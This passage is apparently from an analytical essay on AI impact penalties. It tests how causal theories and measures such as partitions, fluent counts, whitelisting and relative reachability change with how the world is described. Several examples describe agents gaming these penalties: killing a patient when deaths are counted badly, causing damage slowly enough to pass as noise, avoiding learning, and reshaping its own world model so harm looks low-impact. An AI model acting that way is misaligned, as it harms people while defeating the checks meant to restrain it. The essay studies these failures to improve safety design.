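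Philosophers still disagree about this objection. Williamson (2020), in *Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality*, finds it unpersuasive. Zolotarev (2026) defends Lewis in *A Critical Reply to Williamson's "Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality"* and argues that extreme fragility doesn't solve the problem of backup causes anyway.

Lewis's objection is hard for an impact penalty to avoid. If outcomes are extremely fragile, Armstrong and Levinstein's problem returns, because almost anything the agent does will replace most later outcomes with slightly different ones. A philosopher can accept that a death has countless causes and mention only the interesting ones, but the agent would lose reward for every outcome it helped cause.

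### Causation as influence

Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, tried to avoid having to decide how fragile events are. He used the word "alteration" for any very precisely specified version of an event, or a similar event that might have happened instead. He then defined influence as follows:

C influences E if and only if there is a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of C (C₁, C₂, …) and a range of alterations of E (E₁, E₂, …), not all the same, such that E₁ would have occurred if C₁ had, E₂ would have occurred if C₂ had, and so on.

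We change C in various small ways and see whether E changes too. If it does, C influences E. C causes E if a chain of such influences leads from C to E.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, because Billy's rock was just behind. But if she had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Schaffer (2001) illustrates this contrast with a sniper who shoots someone while a dog barks in the distance. Small changes to the shot make a big difference to the death, and the shot, not the barking, is clearly the cause.

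Checking for influence can reveal an agent's control over an outcome when a comparison with inaction does not. In another of Lewis's examples, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. If the major had been silent, the soldiers would still have advanced, because they would have obeyed the sergeant. But they obey the higher rank when orders conflict, so they would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!" If an AI agent were in the major's position, a penalty with an inaction baseline would be zero even though the agent controlled what the soldiers did.

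Influence is difficult to turn into a penalty. Lewis said that it comes in degrees only "in a rough and multidimensional way", because it depends on how many alterations make a difference, how far they are from what actually happened, and how much the effect changes. A designer who needs a single number would have to decide how to weigh these three factors. Williamson argues that influence is too imprecise to serve as an analysis of causation.

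Lewis also accepted that delayers are causes. Doctors treated the outlaw Ned Kelly's wounds so that he would live long enough to hang, and in Lewis's view they were joint causes of the death he actually died. Similarly, the April rain caused the forest to be unburnt in June, and the unburnt forest caused the June fire, so the rain caused the fire. Lewis suggested that we resist this conclusion partly because the rain also prevented an earlier fire, and we wrongly assume that it can't have done both. He admitted some ambivalence.

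Mellor (2004), in *For Facts as Causes and Effects*, rejects the assumption that whenever A causes B and B causes C, A also causes C. The loss of a nail may lead step by step to the loss of a kingdom, but it does not explain the loss of the kingdom or give grounds for predicting it. Mellor's view is a safer basis for a penalty, because if causation always carried over in this way, the agent that served apricots to the capricious voter would be a cause of everything Alice did in office.

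### Facts and omissions

Mellor thinks that most causes and effects are facts. Treating them as facts makes it easier to separate causing something from merely affecting it. In his example, a dentist's injection causes the drilling of a tooth to be painless, but it does not cause there to be any drilling. Similarly, the rain caused the forest fire to be in June, but it did not cause there to be a fire.

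Some philosophers draw this distinction by adding contrasts to causal claims. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a full causal claim has the form "one thing rather than another caused one effect rather than another". The rain, rather than dry weather, caused the forest to burn in June rather than in May, but it did not cause the forest to burn rather than survive. An impact penalty already contrasts the agent's action with doing nothing, but the designer also has to choose a contrast for the outcome.

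The main argument for facts concerns omissions. The encyclopedia gives the example of Anna, who goes on holiday, fails to water her plant, and comes home to find it dead. Her failure to water the plant seems to have caused its death, and her holiday seems to have caused the failure. The failure does not look like an event, because nothing happened, but it is a fact that Anna did not water the plant.

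Defenders of events have several replies:

- David Armstrong denied that omissions are causes at all, since only what is present drives anything in nature. Phil Dowe agrees that they are not strictly causes, but allows them a similar relation to their apparent effects.
- A follower of Kim can say that Anna had the negative property of not watering her plant, and that her having it for a week was an event.
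- H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested that a negative statement describes what someone did by contrast. If Anna took a stroll instead, her failure to water the plant was her stroll.

Mellor argues that there are no negative events. If there is a long spark, there is a spark. But the absence of any spark rules out long sparks and short sparks alike, so a "non-spark" would have to be both long and short, which is impossible. A follower of Kim can survive this argument because she needs only a negative property, not a negative thing, but it does mean that she can't treat omissions just like other events.

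Lewis saw a difficulty in identifying an omission with whatever the person did instead. Suppose Fred takes a nap when he should be taking precautions. Without the nap, he might still not have taken them. To find out what the omission caused, we have to imagine that he took the precautions, not just that he skipped the nap. Likewise, if Anna had not gone for a stroll, she might have read a book while the plant died.

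Treating facts as causes also raises a problem, because it is hard to see how an absence can stand in any relation to a dead plant. Mellor accepts this and concludes that causation is not a relation. He thinks causal claims depend on what would happen with and without the cause. He adds that even an absence has a time and a place, since there is always somewhere that no spark occurs. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, keeps events as causes and effects in the central sense of "cause", but suggests that things other than events can depend on one another. A designer can probably accept Hall's compromise, because her penalty only requires dependence.

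Omissions raise two practical problems for the designer. First, the outcome itself may be an absence. If a robot locks the gardener out, the plant goes unwatered, but a penalty that counts only events will not register any harm to the plant until it dies. Second, the robot may be the one that fails to act. Suppose it normally waters the plant but spends the week fetching parcels, and the plant dies. The plant also dies in the baseline, where the robot does nothing, so the penalty for its death is zero whether the designer counts events or facts. To penalise the omission, she would have to use a baseline in which the robot does what people expect of it.

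### A cure that also kills

Researchers on impact penalties have disagreed about a case that combines several of these difficulties. An AI gives a cancer patient a cure that also kills her at the moment she would have died of the cancer. Some have suggested that the AI is offsetting its impact, which means acting to bring the world back towards the baseline. That description is not obviously right, because it assumes that we can separate the effects of a single action into the cure and the killing.

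How a designer counts deaths can determine whether an agent kills a patient. Suppose a cancer patient would have died on 1 March, but would live for another two years if the agent cured her without killing her. The agent earns 10 points for removing the cancer. If it loses a point for each month in which she is alive but would otherwise have been dead, or dead but would otherwise have been alive, then a normal cure scores −14 and a cure that kills her scores 10, so the agent will kill her. If the designer instead counts only whether she dies at some time, both cures score 10, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that lets her live.

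Now suppose the designer counts particular deaths up to the end of the year, and treats a death from the drug as different from a death from cancer. If the agent loses a point for each death that would not have occurred in the baseline, the normal cure scores 10 and the lethal cure 9. If it also loses a point for each baseline death that does not occur, the scores are 9 and 8. Under both rules the normal cure scores one point more, so the agent lets the patient live. Without the year-end cut-off, the cured patient's death two years later would also count as a new death, and the two cures would score the same.

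This works only if the two deaths are different events, despite happening to the same person at the same time. Peter van Inwagen's "Ability and Responsibility" (1978) would support this. Van Inwagen distinguished responsibility for particular events from responsibility for states of affairs and, as Lewis reports, suggested that an event could not have had causes other than its actual ones. If so, a death caused by the drug could not have been caused by cancer instead. But the state of affairs in which the patient is dead on 1 March is the same either way.

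Lewis rejected van Inwagen's suggestion about events because it would make it trivially true that an effect would not have occurred without its cause. It also conflicts with how we normally think, since we can consider different hypotheses about what caused the same event. The triviality is also a problem for a designer, who would have to know that the drug killed the patient before she could tell that the death was a new one. Van Inwagen's rule therefore can't help her find out what the agent caused.

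We can reasonably hold the agent responsible without settling this dispute. In a story Lewis retells from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist is ready to take control of Jones's brain if he is not about to do what she wants. He does it of his own accord, so she never intervenes. Jones would have behaved the same way whatever his initial brain state, but Lewis concludes that the behaviour is still his own and that he is responsible for it. *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation* (Jovanovic, 2025) uses such cases against Lewis's own theory. The encyclopedia reports near-universal agreement that, in a similar medical case, an accidental morphine overdose caused a terminally ill patient's death, even though her disease would otherwise have killed her.

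### Verdicts on the four kinds of case

The table shows whether each outcome passes the but-for test. Its entries depend on the assumptions that a particular event could not have happened at any other time and that Anna's plant would have survived the year if she had watered it. An undated fact is just the fact that the outcome happened at some time during the year or, for the patient, that she died at some time.

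| Case | Particular event | Dated fact | Undated fact | Fact with a deadline | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastening: a fall breaks a lamp that would not have lasted the year | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Cause |
| Delay: rain postpones a forest fire from May to June | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not a cause |
| Replacement: a drug kills a patient when her cancer would have | Yes, if the manner of death is essential | No | No | No | Cause |
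| Omission: Anna does not water her plant, and it dies | Yes, if omissions can be causes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cause, though some philosophers disagree |

None of the four ways of describing the outcome matches the usual judgement in every case. This fits the conclusion of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of causation in terms of what would otherwise have happened.

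Facts with a deadline come closest, and fail only for the patient, who is dead by 1 March whether the cause is the drug or the cancer. The designer could fix this by including the manner of death, as in "the patient had died of poisoning by 1 March". But she can add too much detail. If she also records which tree the lightning struck, and the lightning in May would have struck a different one, the April rain again counts as a cause of the fire.

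## Calculations on penalties that compare descriptions of the world

The level of detail also matters for penalties that compare two descriptions of the whole world, or of everything in it that the designer has chosen to record. Armstrong and Levinstein compare how probable different futures are with and without the AI. A group of planning researchers count the statements that a plan has made true or false, and Alex Turner penalises changes in what kind of thing an object is. We can test each proposal by redescribing the same world and checking whether the penalty changes. The researchers give few figures for cases like these, so we use invented numbers here.

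### Sorting futures into cells

In Armstrong and Levinstein's setup, a signal switches the AI on after passing through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means that the signal gets through and ¬X that it does not. The designer chooses a huge number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on every variable. If V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is

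R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The AI estimates each cell's probability if the AI is on and if it is off, and R is the largest difference between the two estimates for any one cell.

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only needs to estimate R. The definitions can also be imperfect, so the stock exchange numbers could be whatever comes down a particular wire. Armstrong and Levinstein want variables so diverse that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them, so they include ones that people may not care about, such as how fast Io rotates. They leave out any variable too closely tied to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption.

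This penalty passes the easiest test. Suppose the description already includes whether the vase is broken, and the designer adds whether the owner's wedding present is broken. If the vase is the wedding present in every world she considers, any two worlds with the same value for the old variable also have the same value for the new one, so the cells and R stay the same.

R is even the same whether the description contains one of the four reports about the vase or all of them. If the robot is certain to break the vase, which would certainly have survived otherwise, one cell's probability goes from 0 to 1, so R is 1 in either case. But R is also 1 if the robot breaks a hundred vases. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty with no upper limit, whereas R cannot exceed 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities.

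### Finer cells

The penalty changes when a new variable divides the cells. Suppose an AI would raise the probability that a bridge closes from 0.5 to 0.9. There are two cells, one for each state of the bridge, and both probabilities change by 0.4, so R is 0.4.

Now the designer adds the last two digits of a lottery draw, which the AI does not affect. Each cell splits into 100 equally probable cells. The cell in which the bridge closes and the digits are 37, for example, has a probability of 0.009 with the AI on and 0.005 with it off. R falls to 0.004, although the AI has the same effect on the bridge. If the AI gains 1 point from closing the bridge and the penalty's weight is 10, the penalty drops from 4 points to 0.04, so the AI now has a reason to close it.

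Adding up the differences for all the cells and halving the total avoids this problem. The result, the total variation, is 0.4 before and after the split. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. One family of these raises each difference to a power p, adds up the results and takes the pth root. Splitting every cell into n equal parts multiplies the penalty by n^(1/p − 1). If p is 2, splitting each cell into 100 parts reduces the penalty to a tenth. The penalty stays the same only when p = 1, which gives the plain sum.

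The problem becomes extreme with the billions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind. Suppose humanity is certain to survive without the AI and certain to die out with it. The designer records whether humanity survives, along with thirty tosses of a fair coin. There are about a billion possible sequences of tosses, so each cell has a probability of at most about one in a billion, with or without the AI. R is therefore about one in a billion, while the total variation is 1.

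Armstrong and Levinstein's formula compares combinations of all the variables, and each unpredictable variable makes every combination less probable. The formula works better against an AI that fixes the value of every variable, since this raises the probability of one combination to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein expected extra variables to make the AI's task harder, because it would have to satisfy all the constraints at once, and they picture the variables as the walls of a box that the AI has to stay inside. That picture would fit a penalty that compared each variable separately.

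Total variation has the opposite weakness. Splitting cells can increase it but never reduce it. If the designer describes the world atom by atom, no world with the AI on matches any world with it off, so the total variation is at its maximum of 1 whatever the AI does. The penalty then gives the AI no reason to choose a gentler plan. Arbital's *Low impact* makes a similar point about counting the variables an agent affects, since every act affects all of them to some degree.

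### One variable at a time

We could instead compare the variables one by one and take the largest difference. The thirty coin tosses would then no longer hide human extinction, because the variable for survival would still change by 1. But the result would depend on which variables the designer uses to describe the same cells.

Suppose two power stations each have a 0.5 chance of failing, independently of each other. An AI links them, so that both fail or neither does, each with a probability of 0.5. If the variables are "the north station fails" and "the south station fails", neither probability has changed and the penalty is 0. Suppose the designer then replaces the second variable with "both stations are in the same state". The cells are the same as before, because anyone who knows the state of the north station can work out either version of the second variable from the other. But the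 probability that the stations are in the same state has gone from 0.5 to 1, so the penalty is 0.5.

The choice of units can also affect the penalty. Naiff and Goel restate the partition penalty using features, which are numbers that describe the world, and compare their values directly. One version takes the largest difference in any feature and averages it over the possible baselines. If the designer records air pressure in pascals instead of hectopascals, the difference in air pressure becomes a hundred times larger and may exceed all the others.

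Cells have no units, but the designer still has to divide continuous quantities into ranges. Suppose the AI is certain to raise the air pressure in Dhaka from 1,009.9 to 1,010.1 hectopascals. R is 1 if one range ends at 1,010, but 0 if the nearest boundaries are at 1,005 and 1,015. Armstrong and Levinstein say only that the ranges should be sensible.

They also consider measuring impact by how easily someone could later detect that the AI had been on. If no trace remains of a nineteenth-century Londoner, they argue, that person probably had very little impact. They note that the result depends on how the person is described. We can't tell today whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper who had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but that does not mean he had little impact.

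Their formal version therefore measures the average proportion of the future's data that an ideal reasoner would need to notice the AI. Unlike R, this measure depends on redundancy. If someone makes a hundred copies of every record, a small random sample will contain almost everything, so the reasoner needs a smaller proportion of the data.

### Planets and people

Naiff and Goel think a designer can't get the right cells from natural divisions by ignoring atoms and recording only large objects, such as animals, mountains, planets and galaxies. They argue that in the example of the unbalanced Earth, the shift in the planets' orbits would still outweigh everyone's death in the penalty.

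The example is also a problem for the partition penalty, even though that penalty does not measure mass. Suppose the description includes the planets' positions in a billion years, precisely enough to show the shift. If the AI can predict the shift with certainty, R is already at its maximum of 1, so killing everyone would not add to the penalty. Counting only predictable changes doesn't help, since the AI in the example can estimate where the planets will go.

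The designer can leave out the distant future of the planets, but her reason will be that nobody cares where they end up. Naiff and Goel, like Krakovna, conclude that the penalty has to draw on human values, but they don't think the designer has to get these exactly right. Even if we didn't care about the moon itself, we would count its disappearance as a big impact because it would affect things we do care about. The moon is therefore a useful stand-in for those things, while Neptune's position in a billion years is a bad one because it can change a great deal without anything we value changing.

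Some variables could even leave a disaster unpenalised. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the concept "if ¬X, nothing happens, if X, a nuclear war starts". They discuss it as a bad way for an AI to extend its idea of low impact to new situations, but it would also be a bad variable. It is true both when the AI is off and there is peace and when the AI is on and starts a war, so if it were the only variable, the penalty for the war would be 0.

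The rule against variables closely tied to X would exclude this one. In general, though, Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to tell artificial categories from natural ones. They compare the problem to Nelson Goodman's "grue", a made-up colour word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

### Counting changed fluents

A planning program works out a sequence of actions before carrying out any of them. In STRIPS, a standard way of writing planning problems, the designer describes the world with fluents, basic statements that can change between true and false. A state is the set of fluents that are true. Each action adds some fluents to the set, deletes others, and leaves the rest unchanged.

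Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), use fluents to define side effects. If a plan π achieves the goal G and takes the world from its initial state I to the final state δ(I, π), then:

- f is a fluent side effect if f ∈ δ(I, π), f ∉ I and f ∉ G.
- ¬f is a fluent side effect if f ∈ I and f ∉ δ(I, π).

A fluent therefore counts as a side effect if it has become true without the goal requiring it, or if it has become false. A plan is "fluent-preserving" if no other plan for the same goal has fewer of these side effects. To find such a plan, Klassen and colleagues require the planner, once it has reached the goal, to check every fluent that the goal does not mention. Each check adds a penalty of 1 if the fluent's value differs from its original value and 0 if it doesn't, so the plan with the lowest total penalty changes the fewest fluents.

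The definition counts some changes that nobody would call side effects. If a robot moves a box from A to B, "the box is at A" becomes false, which counts as a side effect. This is harmless as long as the planner compares only plans that move the box, because they all have this side effect.

More seriously, the number of fluents for each object can decide which plan the planner chooses. Suppose plan A breaks a vase and plan B breaks two plates. The designer has given each plate a single fluent, "broken", but could describe the vase in several ways.

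| Fluents for the vase | Plan A: one vase | Plan B: two plates | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken, intact, shards present | 3 | 2 | B |
| Broken, shards present | 2 | 2 | Either |
| Broken | 1 | 2 | A |

The planner breaks two plates to save the vase if three fluents describe the vase, but breaks the vase if only one does. The objects, and the damage from breaking them, are the same in both cases.

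A designer might well include both "broken" and "intact", because in basic STRIPS an action can require a fluent to be true but can't require one to be false. If the robot may put flowers only in an unbroken vase and may throw away only a broken one, she needs both fluents. She could leave "intact" out of the count, since it is always the opposite of "broken". But she can't do the same with "shards present", because someone could sweep up the shards while the vase stayed broken.

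Dividing a map into squares causes a similar problem. In one of Klassen and colleagues' examples, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and each square has its own fluent for oil. Suppose a truck can either leave oil on six squares or take an oil-free route that knocks over eight signs. It will leave the oil. If the designer redraws the map with squares half as wide, the same trail covers about twelve squares, and the truck will knock over the signs instead.

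The count can also be too low. If the only fluent is "some vase is broken", breaking a hundred vases adds the same penalty as breaking one. If no fluent describes broken vases, the planner ignores them. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a description detailed enough to show whether a vase is broken. They also say that counting fluents does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, which is one reason they later define side effects by their consequences for other agents' goals and plans.

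### Approved changes of class

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Turner, posting as TurnTrout, proposed "whitelisting", which means listing the changes an agent may make and penalising all others. The agent divides the world into objects and estimates how likely each object is to belong to each class, such as vase, chair or person. If its actions change these estimates, it is penalised in proportion to the probability that moves from one class to another, unless the change is on the list. The supervisor builds the list from examples, such as videos, of acceptable changes.

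The list has a direction, so a supervisor can approve mending a vase without approving breaking one. Krakovna considered this important because it lets the penalty treat causing irreversible damage differently from preventing it. A measure based only on the distance between two states gives the same result in both directions.

Whitelisting counts kinds of event. If the classes are "vase" and "broken vase", a robot that breaks a vase moves all the probability from the first class to the second, and the penalty is 1 however many shards there are.

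Now the designer adds the class "cracked vase". If the robot bumps the vase twice, the vase first cracks and then breaks. Neither change is on the list, so the penalty is 2. If a single hard blow breaks the vase without it passing through a state the robot would classify as cracked, the penalty is still 1. The new class therefore gives the robot a reason to hit the vase harder.

The new class can also remove the penalty entirely. According to TurnTrout, the whitelist is closed under transitivity, so if it allows changes from class A to class B and from B to C, it also allows changes from A to C. Suppose one example shows a potter deliberately cracking a glaze, and another shows a builder smashing cracked pots for rubble. The whitelist then allows the robot to turn an undamaged vase into a broken one without penalty.

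The penalty also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose that after the bump the agent thinks the vase is equally likely to be cracked or broken. It has lost 1 point. If it looks again and sees that the vase is broken, another 0.5 of probability moves from "cracked" to "broken". The agent loses half a point for looking, although nothing more has happened to the vase. Abram Demski, commenting on TurnTrout's post, pointed out that penalising changes in probability can encourage an agent to learn as little as possible. TurnTrout had noticed this too, but regarded it as part of the wider problem of getting agents to want to know how the world is.

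Very gradual changes might escape the penalty altogether. TurnTrout reduces the penalty for a change in belief if the change is likely to come from noise in the agent's observations. He admits that an agent could exploit this by causing damage so slowly that each step looks like noise.

He also assumes that the agent identifies objects at only one level. Suppose the agent burns down a forest of a thousand trees. The penalty is 1 if the forest is one object and 1,000 if each tree is an object. If the agent also treats each tree's bark as an object and counts all three levels, the penalty is 2,001. The assumption rules out this last total, but someone still has to choose whether to count the forest or the trees.

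Some harms involve no change of class. TurnTrout gives the example of passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive. This erases the data, but the object is still classed as a hard drive, so there is no penalty.

To avoid penalising changes that would have happened anyway, TurnTrout suggests giving each kind of change a quota equal to the number of times it would have occurred if the agent had done nothing. This makes vases interchangeable, so if a cat was going to break a cheap vase, the agent can shut the cat out and break a valuable one without exceeding the quota.

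Delayed damage is harder to deal with. Demski observed that if the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent has no reason to care if all the vases fall over after it has finished. Krakovna gave the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks a few steps later. If the penalty at each step compares the agent's next action with doing nothing from then on, the agent isn't penalised for the breakage, because once the vase is on the belt it will break either way. The agent is penalised only if putting a vase on a belt is itself an unapproved change, but that might be its job if it works in a vase factory. Whoever writes the list would need to know where every belt leads, which Krakovna thought was a lot to expect.

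Turner's answer was to simulate both futures to the end and penalise each breakage once, when assessing the action that leads to it. A breakage would go unpenalised only if it would also have happened without the agent, at the same time, in the same way and to the same object. This treats events as extremely fragile, since a vase that breaks a second earlier than it otherwise would counts as a new breakage.

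### Facts, events and weights

The next table compares the three penalties in simple cases. We assume that the environment is deterministic, that each vase has its own variable, fluent or object, and that no vase would have broken without the agent. We also assume that a broken vase no longer counts as cracked, and that the whitelist allows mending but not damage.

| What happens | Partition (largest difference) | Changed fluents | Whitelisting |
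|---|---|---|---|
| A vase breaks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A vase breaks, and the description also includes "intact" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A vase cracks and then breaks, and the description includes "cracked" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A vase breaks and the robot mends it perfectly | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A hundred vases break | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Penalties that depend on facts can treat a mended vase differently from penalties that depend on events. A perfectly mended vase leaves the same facts about the room's condition as an undamaged one, so the penalty is zero if the designer compares only final states. Whitelisting still penalises the breakage, because it happened. A designer who wants to count events using fluents can add "the vase has been broken", which no action can make false once it is true. This is a fact with a deadline, like those that led to the best verdicts about hastened and delayed outcomes.

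The partition penalty depends on facts but not on how many there are, so it is the same for one vase as for a hundred.

Klassen and colleagues suggest that some fluents, such as one for a broken vase, could have more weight than others. This can correct the choice between the vase and the plates. If each of the vase's three fluents has a weight of one third, plan A scores 1 and plan B scores 2. But breaking the vase scores 1 only if all three fluents change together. If the robot sweeps up the shards, plan A scores only two thirds. The designer may be happy with a lower score for less mess, but by choosing these weights she has decided that the mess is a third of what is bad about breaking a vase.

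For whitelisting, the designer could give each class a number for how bad it is, such as 0 for an intact vase, 0.3 for a cracked one and 1 for a broken one, and penalise the agent by the increase. Cracking the vase and then breaking it adds penalties of 0.3 and 0.7, the same total as breaking it in one blow. To keep counting events, she must not reduce the penalty when things improve. Otherwise, mending the vase cancels the penalty for breaking it, and the total depends only on the final state.

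Naiff and Goel describe a penalty by Charlie Griffin and colleagues whose intermediate terms cancel. At each step, the penalty is the discounted distance from the baseline after the action minus the distance before it, so adding up the steps leaves only the last distance. This removes the double penalty for cracking and then breaking a vase, but a robot that breaks a vase and mends it perfectly receives no penalty overall.

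Increasing the weight on the partition penalty doesn't make it distinguish one vase from a hundred, since multiplying it by ten makes it 10 in both cases. To distinguish them, the designer would have to decide how far apart the cells are, and she would then be measuring the size of the change as well as its probability. A weight also can't account for something the description leaves out, such as the data on the hard drive.

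### When the description itself changes

So far the designer has chosen the description, but an agent may learn a new one. TurnTrout imagines a whitelist that does not allow the agent to break up a tiled floor. The agent later learns to see the floor as many separate tiles. Removing a tile then no longer breaks up any object the agent recognises, so the agent can remove the whole floor without a penalty.

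He suggested replacing classes with a latent space, in which a learned model represents each object as a point and similar objects should be close together. The penalty for a change then depends on its distance from the nearest approved change. This removes the sharp boundary between "vase" and "cracked vase". But TurnTrout noted that whether nearby points correspond to similar objects still needed investigation. A model that stretched one part of the space would also change the penalties there.

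A similar problem arises when a planner learns its fluents from data. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), point out that the person who sets the goal may not know which fluents exist or what they refer to. For example, she may not know how small an object must be before the model counts it as "small". But a large learned vocabulary may include harms she would never have thought of. They want researchers to develop learning methods that capture more of an action's effects than a particular goal requires.

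This would reduce the number of missing fluents but would not remove the reversal between the vase and the plates. A model might learn many fluents for the objects it sees most often and few for the rest. If the designer weights every fluent equally, the planner will then protect common objects at the expense of rare ones.

Naiff and Goel found little research on how impact penalties behave when an agent's model of the world changes. They worry about innocent changes, and also that an agent could alter its own model until harmful actions appeared to have little impact, so that it might do a great deal of damage while its calculated penalty stayed low.

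A later paper, *Planning and Learning for Non-Markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, associates side effects with entire trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of with single steps. Its method learns from recorded trajectories and the severity of their side effects. A designer could use it to penalise a vase's cracking and breaking as one accident, but she would still need severity scores that treat them as one. Whoever provides the scores would therefore have to decide how to count.

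By 2019, Turner had come to think that describing changes in the world was the wrong place to start. He argued that someone who has no idea what anything is made of would find a $20,000 bonus just as significant as someone who does, because both care about what they can now do with the money. On this view, a penalty should measure changes in what agents are able to achieve.

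## Calculations on penalties that count lost options and goals

Two well-known penalties measure an agent's impact by what it can no longer do. Relative reachability depends on which states of the world the agent can still bring about, and attainable utility preservation depends on how well it could still pursue various goals. A designer who uses either penalty doesn't have to decide whether a broken vase and a wet carpet are one outcome or two, but she still has to tell one state or goal from another. We can therefore test these penalties as we tested the others, by redescribing the same world and checking whether the penalty changes.

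### States within reach

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the probability that the agent ever gets from x to y if it does its best to get there. A discounted version also makes y less reachable the more steps the journey takes. If s is the actual state, s′ the baseline and |S| the number of possible states, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

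The sum covers every possible state x, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability. Becoming able to reach new states does not reduce it.

Krakovna and colleagues calculate the penalty in two cases involving two vases that the agent can break but not mend. There are four states, since each vase is either intact or broken. If the agent breaks one vase when both would otherwise have stayed intact, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks one vase when the other would have broken anyway, it loses access only to the state in which just the other is broken, so the penalty is 1/4. Unlike under TurnTrout's quotas, the vases are therefore not interchangeable, and an agent that shuts out the cat and breaks a different vase itself still loses some reward.

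The general rule follows from the definition. With n independent vases there are 2ⁿ states, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is intact. Once it has broken k vases, it can reach only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the penalty is

(2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

The first broken vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.125. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that would distinguish one broken vase from a hundred. This one does, but the penalty for a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for one. From the eleventh vase on, each breakage adds less than 0.0005, so a small convenience would be enough to make the agent keep breaking them.

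The rule does avoid the double counting that we found in whitelisting. If a vase can be intact, cracked or broken, cracking it puts one of the three states out of reach and then breaking it removes another, for a total penalty of 2/3. The penalty for breaking it with a single hard blow is also 2/3, so the rule gives the agent no reason to hit the vase harder.

Relative reachability also tracks which states the agent has lost, whereas empowerment measures only the agent's control over its future. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty for lost empowerment might not count the destruction of the sushi.

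### Where the vase stands and where the shards lie

Adding a second name for the vase does not change relative reachability, because it adds no new states. If the designer also lists impossible combinations, such as a vase that is both intact and broken, every penalty shrinks by the same factor, which she can correct by adjusting β.

The penalty for breaking a vase depends on how much detail the designer records about the shards. Suppose the robot can put the intact vase in any of m places and, once it has broken, can push the shards into any of b arrangements. The robot can reach all m + b states while the vase is intact, but only b after it breaks, so the penalty for breaking it is m/(m + b). If the designer ignores how the shards lie, b is 1 and the penalty is m/(m + 1).

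| What the designer records | Intact states | Broken states | Cost of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether it is broken | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Also which of nine places it stands in | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Also which of nine ways the shards lie, but not where the vase stood | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

These differences can change what the robot does. Suppose it must break either the vase or two lamps. The lamps are screwed to the wall, so each can only be intact or broken, and breaking both incurs a penalty of 0.75. The robot breaks the vase if the designer records only whether the vase is broken, but it breaks the lamps if she also records which of nine possible places the vase is in.

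Losing a vase that can stand in nine places is perhaps worse than losing a lamp that can't move, because the vase gives people more options. But the number of places depends on how finely the designer measures the shelf. It is even harder to see why a detailed description of the shards should make breaking the vase matter less.

Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant for large worlds, in which the agent gets partial credit for reaching a state similar to x. This doesn't solve the problem, because if a broken vase is equally similar to an intact one in each of the nine positions, partial credit reduces every lost position's contribution by the same proportion but the penalty still adds up nine of them. They also suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. A designer could then divide a fixed weight among the nine positions, but she would need to know that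 they are nine versions of much the same thing.

### Turner's case against describing the world

Turner's example of the bonus is one of several that show the difference between changing the world and changing what people can achieve. If something jumbled stars that nobody could ever reach, the universe would change enormously, but we would lose nothing. Losing your keys or failing an important exam can be a disaster, even though hardly any object has changed its class. Turner used examples like these against his own whitelisting proposal.

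Turner also draws on cases where people lose confidence in their picture of the world. Someone who reads a physics textbook, for example, may decide that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner went through such a crisis and remembers being unsure what was a big deal until it ended. He takes this to show that our sense of impact depends on what we want, since during the crisis he didn't know what was worth wanting. One person's memory is not much evidence, and a defender of state-based measures could reply that they were never meant to describe human feelings. The example of the unreachable stars is a better argument, because a penalty that made an agent protect them at our expense would be bad whatever anyone felt.

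The weights that Krakovna and colleagues put on states could exclude the stars. Turner answers that reachability weighted by how much we care is his own theory "with extra steps".

He thinks any description of the world will do, as long as it isn't so crude that everything is a single state, because it has to let us represent what we care about.

This is correct for a fixed goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1 when the vase is intact and 0 otherwise. The agent could achieve 1 before the accident and can achieve only 0 afterwards, so it has lost 1, regardless of how many places the vase could have stood in or how the shards lie. The details that raised relative reachability from 0.1 to 0.9 don't affect this loss.

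### Counting goals

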